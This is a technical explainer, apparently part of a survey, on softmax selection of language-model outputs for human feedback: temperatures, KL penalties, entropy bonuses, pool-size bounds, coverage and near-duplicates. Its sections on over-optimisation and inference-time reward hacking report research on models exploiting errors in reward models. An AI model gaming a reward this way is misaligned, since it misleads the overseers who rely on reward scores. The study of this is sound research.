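The softmax temperature τ is different from the decoding temperature t, which many users know as a setting for generating text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, the program raises every next-token probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. The softmax rule instead applies τ once, to complete responses. Feedback collection can involve both, with t affecting which candidate responses are generated and τ affecting which of them are selected.

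Lowering the temperature on whole responses can rank them differently from lowering it on single words. Suppose a model can produce only three responses, "red car" with probability 0.4 and "blue car" and "blue bus" with 0.3 each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/2 means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. Doing this to whole responses leaves "red car" the most likely, at about 0.47. Doing it to each word makes "red car" the least likely, at about 0.31, because "blue" is the more probable first word.

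| Response | Original probability | Response-level temperature 1/2 | Token-level temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 0.400 | 0.471 | 0.308 |
| blue car | 0.300 | 0.265 | 0.346 |
| blue bus | 0.300 | 0.265 | 0.346 |

At the response level, squaring the probabilities gives 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum keeps the order. At the token level, the first word is "red" with probability 0.4 and "blue" with probability 0.6. Squaring and rescaling changes these to 0.308 and 0.692. "Red" is always followed by "car", so "red car" has probability 0.308. "Blue" still splits evenly between two responses, which gives each 0.346, so "red car" drops from first place to last.

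Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a similar example to show that the two operations differ, contrary to common belief. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Response-level scaling divides every response by the same constant, while token-level scaling divides by a separate constant at each step, which depends on the words so far. In the example, the token-level constants multiply to 0.52 for "red car" but only 0.26 for the other two responses, so those two gain twice as much from the rescaling.

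Token-level and response-level scaling can give the same response very different probabilities. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, constructs a model whose most likely first token leads to a huge number of different responses. If that token has probability 10/11 and leads to 10,000 equally likely endings, while the alternative leads to only one, then at temperature 1/2 the single-ending response has a probability of 1% under token-level scaling and 99% under response-level scaling.

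The same paper compared token-level scaling with its own approximation to response-level scaling on MATH500, a set of competition problems, at a temperature of 1/4. Accuracy was 68.3% with token-level scaling and 79.0% with the approximation for a seven-billion-parameter maths model, and 66.4% and 68.8% for Phi-4-mini, a smaller general model. These gains may not measure the effect of exact response-level scaling, because *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that existing samplers do not accurately reproduce the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computing.

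Response-level scaling is difficult because a model writes from left to right. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharpen Without Search* that the correct next-token probabilities under this scaling depend on every possible continuation. Selecting from a candidate pool avoids this problem because the responses are already complete, so the program only has to add up N exponentials. At any τ, a candidate with a higher predicted reward has a higher chance of selection.

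### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

When developers train a language model with a KL penalty, a single weight usually does two jobs. The penalty is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - H(\pi)$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The sum on the right, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, which is large when π often produces responses that were unlikely under π_ref. Reducing the penalty's weight to let π move further from π_ref therefore also reduces the reward for variety.

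Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two jobs separate weights, τ for entropy and β for cross-entropy. They call the method Soft Preference Learning. The Lagrange argument that yields the softmax now gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\, e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}$$

and setting β equal to τ recovers the ordinary KL penalty.

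"Softmax selection of model outputs for human feedback" gives the example of a population in which 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. Developers typically set the penalty weight β between 0.01 and 0.1. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the two responses equal probability, the trained model favors the majority's response by odds of (0.8/0.2)¹⁰, or about a million to one. Raising the temperature τ to 1 while keeping β at 0.1 restores the 80/20 split.

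In the main experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of chatbot answers. They held β at 0.1 and varied τ from 0.1 to 1.1. The baseline was a model they trained with direct preference optimisation and sampled at decoding temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and calculated the diversity scores from 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. On all nine plots, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than raising the decoding temperature. On six, it also beat the baseline combined with filters that remove unlikely tokens. A language model did much of the judging, and the scores for diversity of content fell at the highest temperatures, so not every measure reliably reflects useful variety.

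High decoding temperatures did worse because errors accumulate over a long response. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, only 13% of 200-token responses will contain no nonsense. At a decoding temperature of 1.4, one of the baseline's two-sentence stories broke down into fragments of computer code.

A second experiment gave models 128 attempts at each maths problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On the hardest problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, Soft Preference Learning scored 10% above the standard baseline and 4% above the baseline with a raised decoding temperature. Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match the standard baseline's score with 128. The standard baseline did best on easy and medium problems, as expected when the most likely answer is usually correct.

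The best results came from values of τ between 0.1, which gives the ordinary KL penalty, and 1, which reproduces the population's preferences. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some disagreement in the data is random error, in which case favouring the majority corrects mistakes. The same reasoning applies to choosing responses for labelling, so a τ of 1 isn't necessarily the best setting, even though it is easy to interpret in terms of people's preferences.

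### Temperatures that adapt during training

A single temperature may be too low for some prompts and too high for others. In 2026, several groups developed ways to adjust the decoding temperature automatically during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. None of this work addresses how to choose the responses that people label.

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, set the temperature for each prompt from the model's recent success rate on it. Their method fits a probability distribution to past successes and failures, with older attempts counting less, and draws an estimate p from it. It compares p with a target rate p̃ and sets

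$$t = b^{h}, \qquad h = \begin{cases} (\tilde p - p)/\tilde p & \text{if } p \le \tilde p \\ (\tilde p - p)/(1 - \tilde p) & \text{if } p > \tilde p \end{cases}$$

where b is a number above 1. With b = 1.5 and a target of 0.5, a prompt with an estimated success rate of 10% gets a temperature of 1.38, and one with 90% gets 0.72. Hard prompts thus produce more varied attempts, which makes sense if the model's usual approach keeps failing.

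The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on two puzzles, with five runs for each setting. On Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into place, the method raised PPO's success rate on a single attempt from 46.5% to 61.1%. The share of puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 55.0% to 69.7%, which was still below the model's 76.6% before training. On FrozenLake, a navigation puzzle, the gains with PPO were smaller. The single-attempt rate rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, and the 128-attempt rate rose from 74.1% to 80.0%.

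Dang and colleagues instead adjust the temperature at each training step, using the same value for all prompts. Their method favours temperatures at which the successful attempts would have been more likely. On five maths benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 44.5%, compared with 42.6% for the best of three fixed temperatures. The advantage did not hold up in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), where the method averaged 38.8% with a four-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks, below the 39.6% from a fixed temperature of 1.2. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which chooses a temperature at every token from the model's internal state, reached 40.9%, so adapting the temperature seems to improve only slightly on a well-chosen constant.

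These methods would need a different signal to work with human feedback. They raise the temperature when a checker rejects every attempt at a problem, but a forced choice between two responses always produces a winner, even if both are bad.

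## From a handful of candidates to the model's whole output distribution

The softmax rule chooses among N candidates, but the base model could have written vastly many other responses. Across many prompts and pools, sampling candidates and then selecting from them gives every possible response some overall probability of being shown to a person. An entropy bonus within the pool keeps these probabilities close to the base model's own.

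### Pool entropy as a KL penalty

At a very high temperature the rule picks a candidate at random. Each candidate is an independent sample from the base model, so uniform selection reproduces the base model's output distribution exactly, whatever the size of the pool, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of response y, and let π be some other distribution that the developer would like to sample from. The developer can imitate π by giving each candidate a selection probability that reflects how much more π favours it than the base model does:

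$$p_i = \frac{\pi(y_i)}{N\,\pi_0(y_i)}$$

The ratio π/π₀ averages 1 over samples from the base model, so in a large pool these probabilities add up to about 1. The KL divergence of π from the base model is also an average over base-model samples, and the pool gives an estimate of it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i N p_i \ln (N p_i) = \ln N - H(p)$$

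The same substitution turns the expected reward under π into Σ pᵢr̂ᵢ. Putting the two together gives

$$E_\pi[\hat r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \approx \sum_i p_i \hat r_i + \tau H(p) - \tau \ln N$$

The last term is a constant, so the probabilities that maximise reward plus pool entropy also approximately maximise reward minus a penalty on KL divergence from the base model. Kobayashi uses this step to derive the softmax for robot actions.

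Over all possible responses, the distribution that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is the tilted distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}$$

Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base model is the prior, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence that updates it.

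The softmax formula for a pool doesn't include the base model's probabilities, but they affect selection by determining how often each response appears in the pool. Suppose the base model can write only A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 and the usual predicted rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. A pool of 1,000 would hold about 100 copies of A and 500 of D. At τ = 1, each copy of A is 7.39 times as likely to be shown as each copy of D, but there are about five times as many copies of D. The tilted distribution gives A a probability of 0.32, B and C 0.23 each, and D 0.21. D's probability was only 0.07 in the pool with one copy of each response.

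### How large the pool has to be

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses how closely the output of ordinary softmax selection from N independent responses matches the tilted distribution. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) identifies the softmax draw as importance resampling, a standard statistical method for turning samples from one distribution into approximate samples from another.

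The probability that the procedure outputs y is exactly

$$\pi_N(y) = \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}\; E\!\left[\frac{1}{\bar Z}\right], \qquad \bar Z = \frac{1}{N}\Big(e^{\hat r(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{\hat r(Y_i)/\tau}\Big)$$

where the Yᵢ are the other candidates. Z̄ is the average exponential in a pool that contains y. As N grows, Z̄ settles at Z, and the formula becomes the tilted distribution.

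The paper then bounds the remaining gap. The average of 1/Z̄ is at least 1 divided by the average of Z̄, which puts a floor under π_N(y). Averaging the resulting log ratios, and using the fact that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_N) \le \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{N}\Big) \le \frac{1}{N}\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)$$

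CV is the standard deviation of exp(r̂/τ) over base-model samples, divided by its mean. The second inequality requires rewards between 0 and 1, and sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2.

At τ = 0.5 and N = 16, the bound is about 0.09 nats. This corresponds to the running example at τ = 1, with its scores halved to fit between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.1, the squared sinh is about 5,500, so the bound falls below 1 nat only when the pool has more than about 5,500 candidates. The paper also uses the bound to show that the divergence is at most ε whenever τ is at least 1/ln(1 + 4Nε). For ε = 0.1 nats, a τ of 1.05 is enough with four candidates, 0.50 with 16 and 0.27 with 100.

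*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims a matching lower rate, meaning that the divergence cannot in general shrink faster than 1/N. But the paper's formula for π_N gives a faster decrease in a simple case. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and τ = 0.5, the exact divergence is 0.018 nats at N = 4, 0.0029 at N = 8 and about 0.0006 at N = 16. Each doubling of N cuts the divergence by more than a factor of four, whereas a 1/N rate would only halve it. The upper bound still holds, but it can be very loose.

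A separate theorem covers reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected predicted reward falls short of the tilted distribution's by a fraction of at most

$$\frac{M}{M + N}, \qquad M = \frac{e^{1/\tau}}{Z} - 1$$

M is at most e^(1/τ) − 1, which is 6.4 at τ = 0.5. The shortfall with 16 candidates at that temperature is therefore at most 29%.

### Enlarging the pool or lowering the temperature

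Raising N and lowering τ both increase the expected predicted reward, but they approach different limits. The paper illustrates this with a base model that can write three responses: a common one with probability 0.75 and reward 0.016, a middling one with probability 0.20 and reward 0.164, and a rare one with probability 0.05 and reward 0.820. The table shows several cases.

| Method | Common | Middling | Rare | Expected reward | KL from base model |
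|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Softmax, pool of 4, τ = 0.43 | 0.650 | 0.224 | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.05 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.185 | 0.239 | 0.42 |
| Tilted distribution, τ = 0.43 | 0.553 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.923 | 0.770 | 2.62 |

With τ fixed at 0.43, a larger pool brings the procedure closer to the tilted distribution. The rare response's share rises from 12.6% with four candidates to at least 23.0% with 100, toward a limit of 23.9%.

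With the pool fixed at four, lowering τ brings the procedure closer to best-of-4, which is the softmax rule at a temperature of zero. The rare response's share then levels off at 18.5%, because the other 81.5% of pools do not contain it and the rule can select only from the pool at any temperature.

Best-of-4 and the tilted distribution at τ = 0.43 have the same expected reward, but best-of-4 is twice as far from the base model. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, while the softmax also takes into account the size of the differences in reward. Best-of-4 raises the probability of the middling response from 20% to 50% because that response has a higher reward than the common one, even though the difference is only 0.148.

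The small pool's softmax is nearly optimal for its expected reward of 0.151. The lowest KL divergence possible at that reward is also about 0.05 nats, achieved by the tilted distribution with τ = 0.75. In this example, sampling only four candidates has much the same effect as raising the temperature. Best-of-n comes near the optimum only at around n = 50, where its KL divergence is 2.62 nats and the minimum for the same reward is 2.55.

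*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives developers a more realistic guide to pool size than the worst-case bound. It proves that, in fairly general settings, accurate estimates need roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplies the samples. In the three-response example at τ = 0.1, that divergence is 2.9 nats, so the pool needs on the order of 18 candidates. This fits with the rare response appearing about once in 20 samples. The comparable figure from the sinh bound, which has to cover every possible base model, is 5,500.

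Strong tilting requires more samples as responses get longer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* considers a toy model in which tokens are independent and a response's reward is the average over its tokens. Averages over many tokens vary little, so responses score about the same. Sixteen responses of 200 tokens have at most a 6% chance of including one that beats the mean by 0.12. Selecting token by token would need far fewer samples but would require running the reward model at every step. Tokens in real text are not independent, so only the general tendency carries over.

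The pool also limits how far selection can move from the base model. The procedure can output a response only if it appears in the pool, and the chance of that is at most N times the base model's probability. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of any response by N at most, and the KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed ln N. This holds at every temperature and for every reward model, however bad. Aminian and colleagues give a tighter limit when predicted rewards lie between 0 and R:

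$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \ln \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)e^{-R/\tau}}$$

With R = 2, τ = 1 and 16 candidates, this is 1.66 nats, while ln N is 2.77. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives guarantees of this kind from the pool's softmax weights, without assuming bounded rewards.

### Entropy over every possible string

A developer could instead reward the entropy of the model's whole output distribution and leave the base model out of the objective. The optimal probability of each output y is then proportional to exp(r̂(y)/τ). In the example with unequal base probabilities, A would have probability 0.53 and D 0.07, regardless of how often the base model produces them.

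*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a formula that connects the two objectives by raising the base model's probability to a power α before tilting. In a pool, this means adding (α − 1) ln π₀(y) to each candidate's r̂/τ. The added term is zero when α = 1, which gives ordinary softmax selection. Setting α = 0 removes the base model's influence, and the term becomes −ln π₀(y), a bonus that is larger for less probable candidates.

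That bonus might do no harm among four sensible responses, but it is disastrous when applied to all possible strings. The base model would practically never write E, a string of random tokens with a predicted reward of 0, but the optimum gives E the same probability as D, and there are vastly more strings like E than sensible responses. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over strings of 20 tokens has an entropy of 238 nats. At τ = 1, the entropy bonus for writing random tokens would outweigh a loss of more than 200 units of reward.

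Researchers have seen milder versions of this when adding an entropy bonus at each token during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model's probabilities for the first token before and after such training. Before training, meaningful tokens held nearly all the probability. Afterwards, the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top.

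According to *TRE* (2026), the damage grows with length because small errors accumulate, as they do at high decoding temperatures. In its experiments, the weakest bonus tested helped clearly at a length of 32 but not at 512. One remedy, from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), is to compute entropy only over tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Sampling a candidate pool similarly restricts whole responses.

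Entropy bonuses do not always fail. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites strong results both with and without them.

### Training with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025) compared the two objectives in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. They divided the entropy bonus by response length, so it was not exactly the whole-string entropy above. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against reference summaries.

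With the smaller model, well-behaved KL-penalised runs won about 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. At the learning rate that suited the KL penalty, every run with an entropy bonus over-optimised, meaning the model learned to exploit errors in the reward model and its summaries got worse. At a tenth of that learning rate, runs with the bonus did reasonably well. But a run with the bonus set to zero also won about half its comparisons, so the improvement probably came from the slower training.

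The larger model did worse, and none of its runs with an entropy bonus beat the model they started from, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one at which the KL penalty worked well. Entropy also rose in the over-optimised runs and fell or held steady in the good ones, so the bonus rewarded a change that accompanied over-optimisation.

The KL penalty did not always prevent over-optimisation either, and in one of Çağatan and Akgün's runs it was too weak to do so. Distance from the starting model does not fully explain collapse, since the two model sizes trained with an entropy bonus ended at almost the same KL divergence but only the larger one collapsed. The experiments cover one task and two small models from the same family.

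These failures do not directly apply to selection from a pool. Pool entropy acts as a KL penalty, the term that kept training stable, and selection cannot raise any response's probability more than N-fold. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model produced by the last one. Çağatan and Akgün provide some indirect support by showing that SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons without a reference model, optimises a version of the same entropy objective, and it performs well. They suggest that the fixed data help keep it stable.

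The results do matter for a developer who retrains the candidate-writing model between rounds of feedback. High entropy over the pool keeps selection close to whichever model wrote the current candidates. If that model has already drifted towards exploiting the reward model, its pool will be full of exploitative responses, and high-entropy selection will pick many of them. Preventing the drift requires a KL penalty, or something similar, in the training step.

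### Tilting towards a reward that is partly wrong

A KL penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, but it does not correct the scores. Suppose the reward model predicts 2 for A, whose true reward is 0.5, and the other three scores are right. With one copy of each response in the pool, showing all four equally often gives an expected true reward of 0.625, and always showing A gives 0.5. The softmax reaches its highest expected true reward, 0.667, at τ = 1.44. At higher temperatures it makes too little use of the correct scores for B, C and D, and at lower temperatures it shows A too often because of its inflated score.

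Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) characterise this optimum in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. As 1/τ rises, expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and predicted reward under the current distribution. Sharper selection helps while this covariance is positive and starts to hurt when it reaches zero. Finding that point requires a sample of responses with known true rewards, or at least a more trustworthy judge.

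One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the predicted reward misleading for only the top 5%. Softmax selection at the best temperature then beat best-of-n by about 10% in true reward once n reached about 50. Another experiment used small reward models trained on labels from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. In the runs where best-of-n first improved and then declined, a well-chosen temperature kept softmax selection near the peak.

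Softmax selection gives less protection when the temperature is poorly chosen. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) enlarged the candidate pool from 1 to 1,024 on maths and multiple-choice questions. As the pool grew, accuracy under both best-of-n and softmax selection typically rose and then fell, while predicted reward kept rising.

Hsu and colleagues compared these with weights that rise linearly with the score. Replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio π/π₀, gives linear weights. The same substitution as before turns χ² divergence over a pool into NΣpᵢ² − 1, the quadratic penalty that produces sparsemax. Linear weighting resisted over-optimisation but stopped improving early. The team's method moves between exponential and linear weights according to how the scores on each prompt cluster near the top, and reached higher accuracy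 than linear weighting without the later decline.

The case against best-of-n depends partly on how performance is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that numerical true reward means little when people only compare pairs. They measure win rate instead, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then optimal, although too large an n still leads to over-optimisation. Choosing n is hard because predicted reward doesn't show when n is too large. On school maths problems, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found that predicted reward kept rising with n after accuracy had peaked.

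In all of these studies, the selected response is the final answer, so showing an overrated one is only a loss. When responses are selected for labelling, showing an overrated one also exposes the error. The best temperature for labelling may therefore be lower than the one that maximises true reward, at least while the main errors are overrated responses rather than underrated ones.

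## What coverage means, and when entropy fails to provide it

Coverage is how well the labelled responses represent those the reward model must later score accurately. It depends on both the sampling distribution q, from which the labelled responses are drawn, and the target distribution π, from which the responses to be scored are drawn. The target is usually the output distribution of the language model after training. Entropy depends on q alone, so an entropy bonus improves coverage only if sampling more evenly yields more of the responses that are likely under π but underrepresented among those labelled.

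### Support, density ratios and features

Support requires only that q give nonzero probability to every response π can produce. A response that turns up once in a million draws counts the same as one that turns up half the time.

Density-ratio coverage takes frequency into account. The ratio π(y)/q(y) is how many times likelier response y is under the target than under the sampling distribution. A strict version of the measure is the largest ratio over all responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the average ratio over draws from the target:

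$$\kappa = E_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

Both versions equal 1 when the distributions match, and both are infinite if q cannot produce something that π can.

Feature coverage concerns the properties of responses instead of the individual responses. Each response has a feature vector φ(y), a list of numbers such as the language model's internal representation of it. The covariance matrix

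$$V(q) = E_{y \sim q}\big[(\phi(y) - \bar\phi)(\phi(y) - \bar\phi)^\top\big]$$

records how the features vary around their average, and vᵀV(q)v is the variance along any direction v. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define the coverage coefficient as the smallest κ for which

$$v^\top V(\pi)\, v \le \kappa\; v^\top V(q)\, v \quad \text{for every direction } v$$

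A small κ means that the labelled responses vary along every direction in which the target responses vary.

In the running example, suppose A is correct and clear, B is correct but unclear, C is clear but wrong, and D is neither. Their feature vectors are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If correctness and clarity are worth one unit each, the rewards are again 2, 1, 1 and 0. The target is the softmax at τ = 1, which gives probabilities of 0.534, 0.197, 0.197 and 0.072. The table compares four ways of choosing which outputs people label.

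| Sampling probabilities of A, B, C, D | Full support | Largest density ratio | Average density ratio | Feature coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Yes | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | No | Infinite | Infinite | 1.8 |
| 0.001, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Yes | 534 | 286 | 1.8 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | Yes | 197 | 45 | 99 |

In the second row, nobody sees A, yet feature coverage is good. Comparing B with D measures the value of correctness, comparing C with D measures the value of clarity, and A's reward is the sum of the two. In the fourth row, people see A constantly, but nearly every pair consists of two correct responses, so the labels provide almost no information about the value of correctness. The fourth row ranks above the third by density ratios but below it by the feature coefficient.

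Feature coverage relies on the strong assumption that reward is a weighted sum of known features. If people give extra credit to a response that is both correct and clear, so that A deserves a 3, comparisons among B, C and D will never reveal that extra credit. Errors also add up across features, so a reward model that overrates correctness and clarity by 0.1 each will overrate B and C by 0.1 and A by 0.2.

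Kim and colleagues show that, for a given target, the feature coefficient never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be far smaller. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares a density-ratio condition, which applies to targets within a fixed KL divergence of the base model, with a feature-style condition, which applies to every response. Neither condition implies the other. A sampling rule may therefore provide good coverage under one theorem's definition but not under another's.

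### Why poor coverage magnifies a reward model's errors

Suppose the reward model's scores have a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from q, after removing any constant offset, which comparisons cannot reveal. Weighting each response by π/q turns an average over q into an average over π. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error on the target:

$$E_\pi |\hat r - r| = E_q\!\left[\frac{\pi}{q}\,|\hat r - r|\right] \le \sqrt{E_q\!\left[\frac{\pi^2}{q^2}\right]}\;\varepsilon = \sqrt{\kappa}\;\varepsilon$$

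Here κ is the average density ratio. In the table's third row it is 286, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the sampled responses allows an average error of 1.7 on the target. Response A appears only once in 1,000 draws in that row, so its score could be wrong by 3.2 units without raising the root-mean-square error above 0.1. Uniform sampling would limit the average error on the target to 0.12.

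Using the scores more cleverly cannot remove this dependence. Huang and colleagues consider any method that picks a response using an imperfect reward model and samples from a base model, which plays the role of q. They prove that for every coverage level κ from 16 up to the largest the base model allows, there are cases in which the method's expected true reward is at least √κ ε/4 below the target's. At κ = 286 and ε = 0.1, that is a loss of 0.42.

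The argument for features is similar. If e is the error in the fitted feature weights, the variance of the resulting score errors is eᵀV(π)e over target responses and eᵀV(q)e over sampled ones, so the first is at most κ times the second. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that with n comparisons and d features, the squared error along the directions in which the compared pairs differ is at most roughly d/n, up to constants that depend on the range of rewards. The squared error on the target can be κ times larger. The case in the fourth row of the table would need about 125 times as many comparisons as uniform sampling to get the same guarantee.

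This calculation depends only on differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the same vectors as A and B above. Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, but the gap in their rewards does not depend on it. The missing information matters only when the target includes responses that differ in the first feature.

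They also construct a problem with four possible responses and a sampling distribution for which always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of expected reward, for any number of comparisons n > 1. In the same problem, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a method that lowers the scores of poorly covered responses. Later theorems about learning from softmax samples also rely on coverage, usually as a condition on the base model.

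### The probability floor under softmax selection

The softmax rule guarantees support within the candidate pool, and it is easy to calculate how much probability the lowest-scoring candidate keeps. The numerator of its softmax probability is exp(r_min/τ), and the denominator is a sum of N terms, none larger than exp(r_max/τ). Every candidate therefore has probability

$$p_i \ge \frac{1}{N}\, e^{-(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\tau}$$

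In the example at τ = 1, the floor is 0.034 and D's actual probability is 0.072. At τ = 0.25, the floor is 0.00008 and D's probability is 0.0003. The floor also limits the density ratio for any target distribution over the same pool. This limit is about 30 at τ = 1 and about 12,000 at τ = 0.25.

As the pool size N grows, limiting the lost reward requires a lower temperature τ, but keeping a minimum chance of selection for each candidate requires a higher one. If scores span 2 units, guaranteeing each candidate a 1% chance requires a τ of at least 0.62 with four candidates and 1.09 with 16. With 100 candidates, only uniform selection gives each one a 1% chance.

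A 7% chance of drawing D does little to correct its score on one prompt, since people usually label a single pair per prompt. The floor is more useful across prompts. If a large dataset contains many pools like this one, 20,000 draws from them would include about 1,450 responses like D at τ = 1, compared with about six at τ = 0.25. The 1,450 would be enough to expose a systematic error in how the reward model scores such responses.

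The guarantee also depends on the scores being roughly right. If D's true reward is 3 but its score is 0, and the target has a temperature of 1, softmax selection undersamples D by a factor of about 8 at τ = 1 and about 1,900 at τ = 0.25. When every score is within τ of the truth, the softmax numerator and denominator are each off by a factor of at most e, so each probability is off by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Zhao and colleagues use a bound of this kind to show that responses from an intermediate model can cover those of the final one.

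The floor doesn't account for how much is already known about D from earlier labels. Rules that use the reward model's uncertainty are meant to account for this.

### Near-duplicates

Language models often write the same answer several times in slightly different words. Suppose the pool contains A, B, C and D, plus three paraphrases of A that also have a predicted reward of 2. At τ = 1 the exponentials now add up to 35.99. Each version of A has a probability of 0.205, B and C have 0.076 each, and D has 0.028.

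Entropy over the seven candidates is 1.79 nats, up from 1.16 with four. But A's meaning now takes 82% of the draws instead of 53%, and the entropy over distinct meanings has fallen to 0.65. The two figures are linked by an exact formula:

$$H(\text{candidates}) = H(\text{meanings}) + P(\text{A's meaning}) \ln 4$$

The last term is 1.14 nats, all of which comes from variety in wording. The objective, expected reward plus entropy, has also risen from 2.63 to 3.58, so a developer who monitors it would conclude that selection had improved.

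Fixing the entropy and letting a program solve for the temperature works even worse. Suppose the target is 1.16 nats, the entropy of the original pool at τ = 1. The four versions of A tie for the top score, so the entropy never falls below ln 4 = 1.39 nats, however low τ goes. The program can't bring the entropy down to the target, so it pushes τ towards zero and stops showing B, C and D.

Duplicates carry some information. If the base model writes A's answer four times as often as the others, a trained model will probably favour it too, so labelling it often gives good density-ratio coverage of that model's output. But two independent draws from the seven-candidate pool both have A's meaning 67% of the time, compared with 29% before, and the reward model learns little from such pairs.

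### How duplicates distort the fitted reward

Near-duplicates also change what a reward model learns from people's labels. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the rewards that the standard Bradley–Terry fit assigns, even with unlimited comparisons. The effect comes from disagreement between people. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the standard fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, so copies of a response count as extra opponents.

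For example, suppose 60% of people prefer Y to X, 80% prefer X to Z, and 55% prefer Y to Z. X has the highest average win rate, at 60%, and Y is second at 57.5%. Adding a copy of Y lowers X's average to 53.3%, because X now faces two opponents that most people prefer to it. Y ties with its copy and averages 55%, so it now ranks first even though people's preferences haven't changed.

Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the effect with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used the same model to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original set of descriptions, the standard fit gave the highest average reward to descriptions that mentioned romance. After they added near-copies, descriptions that mentioned art had the highest average reward.

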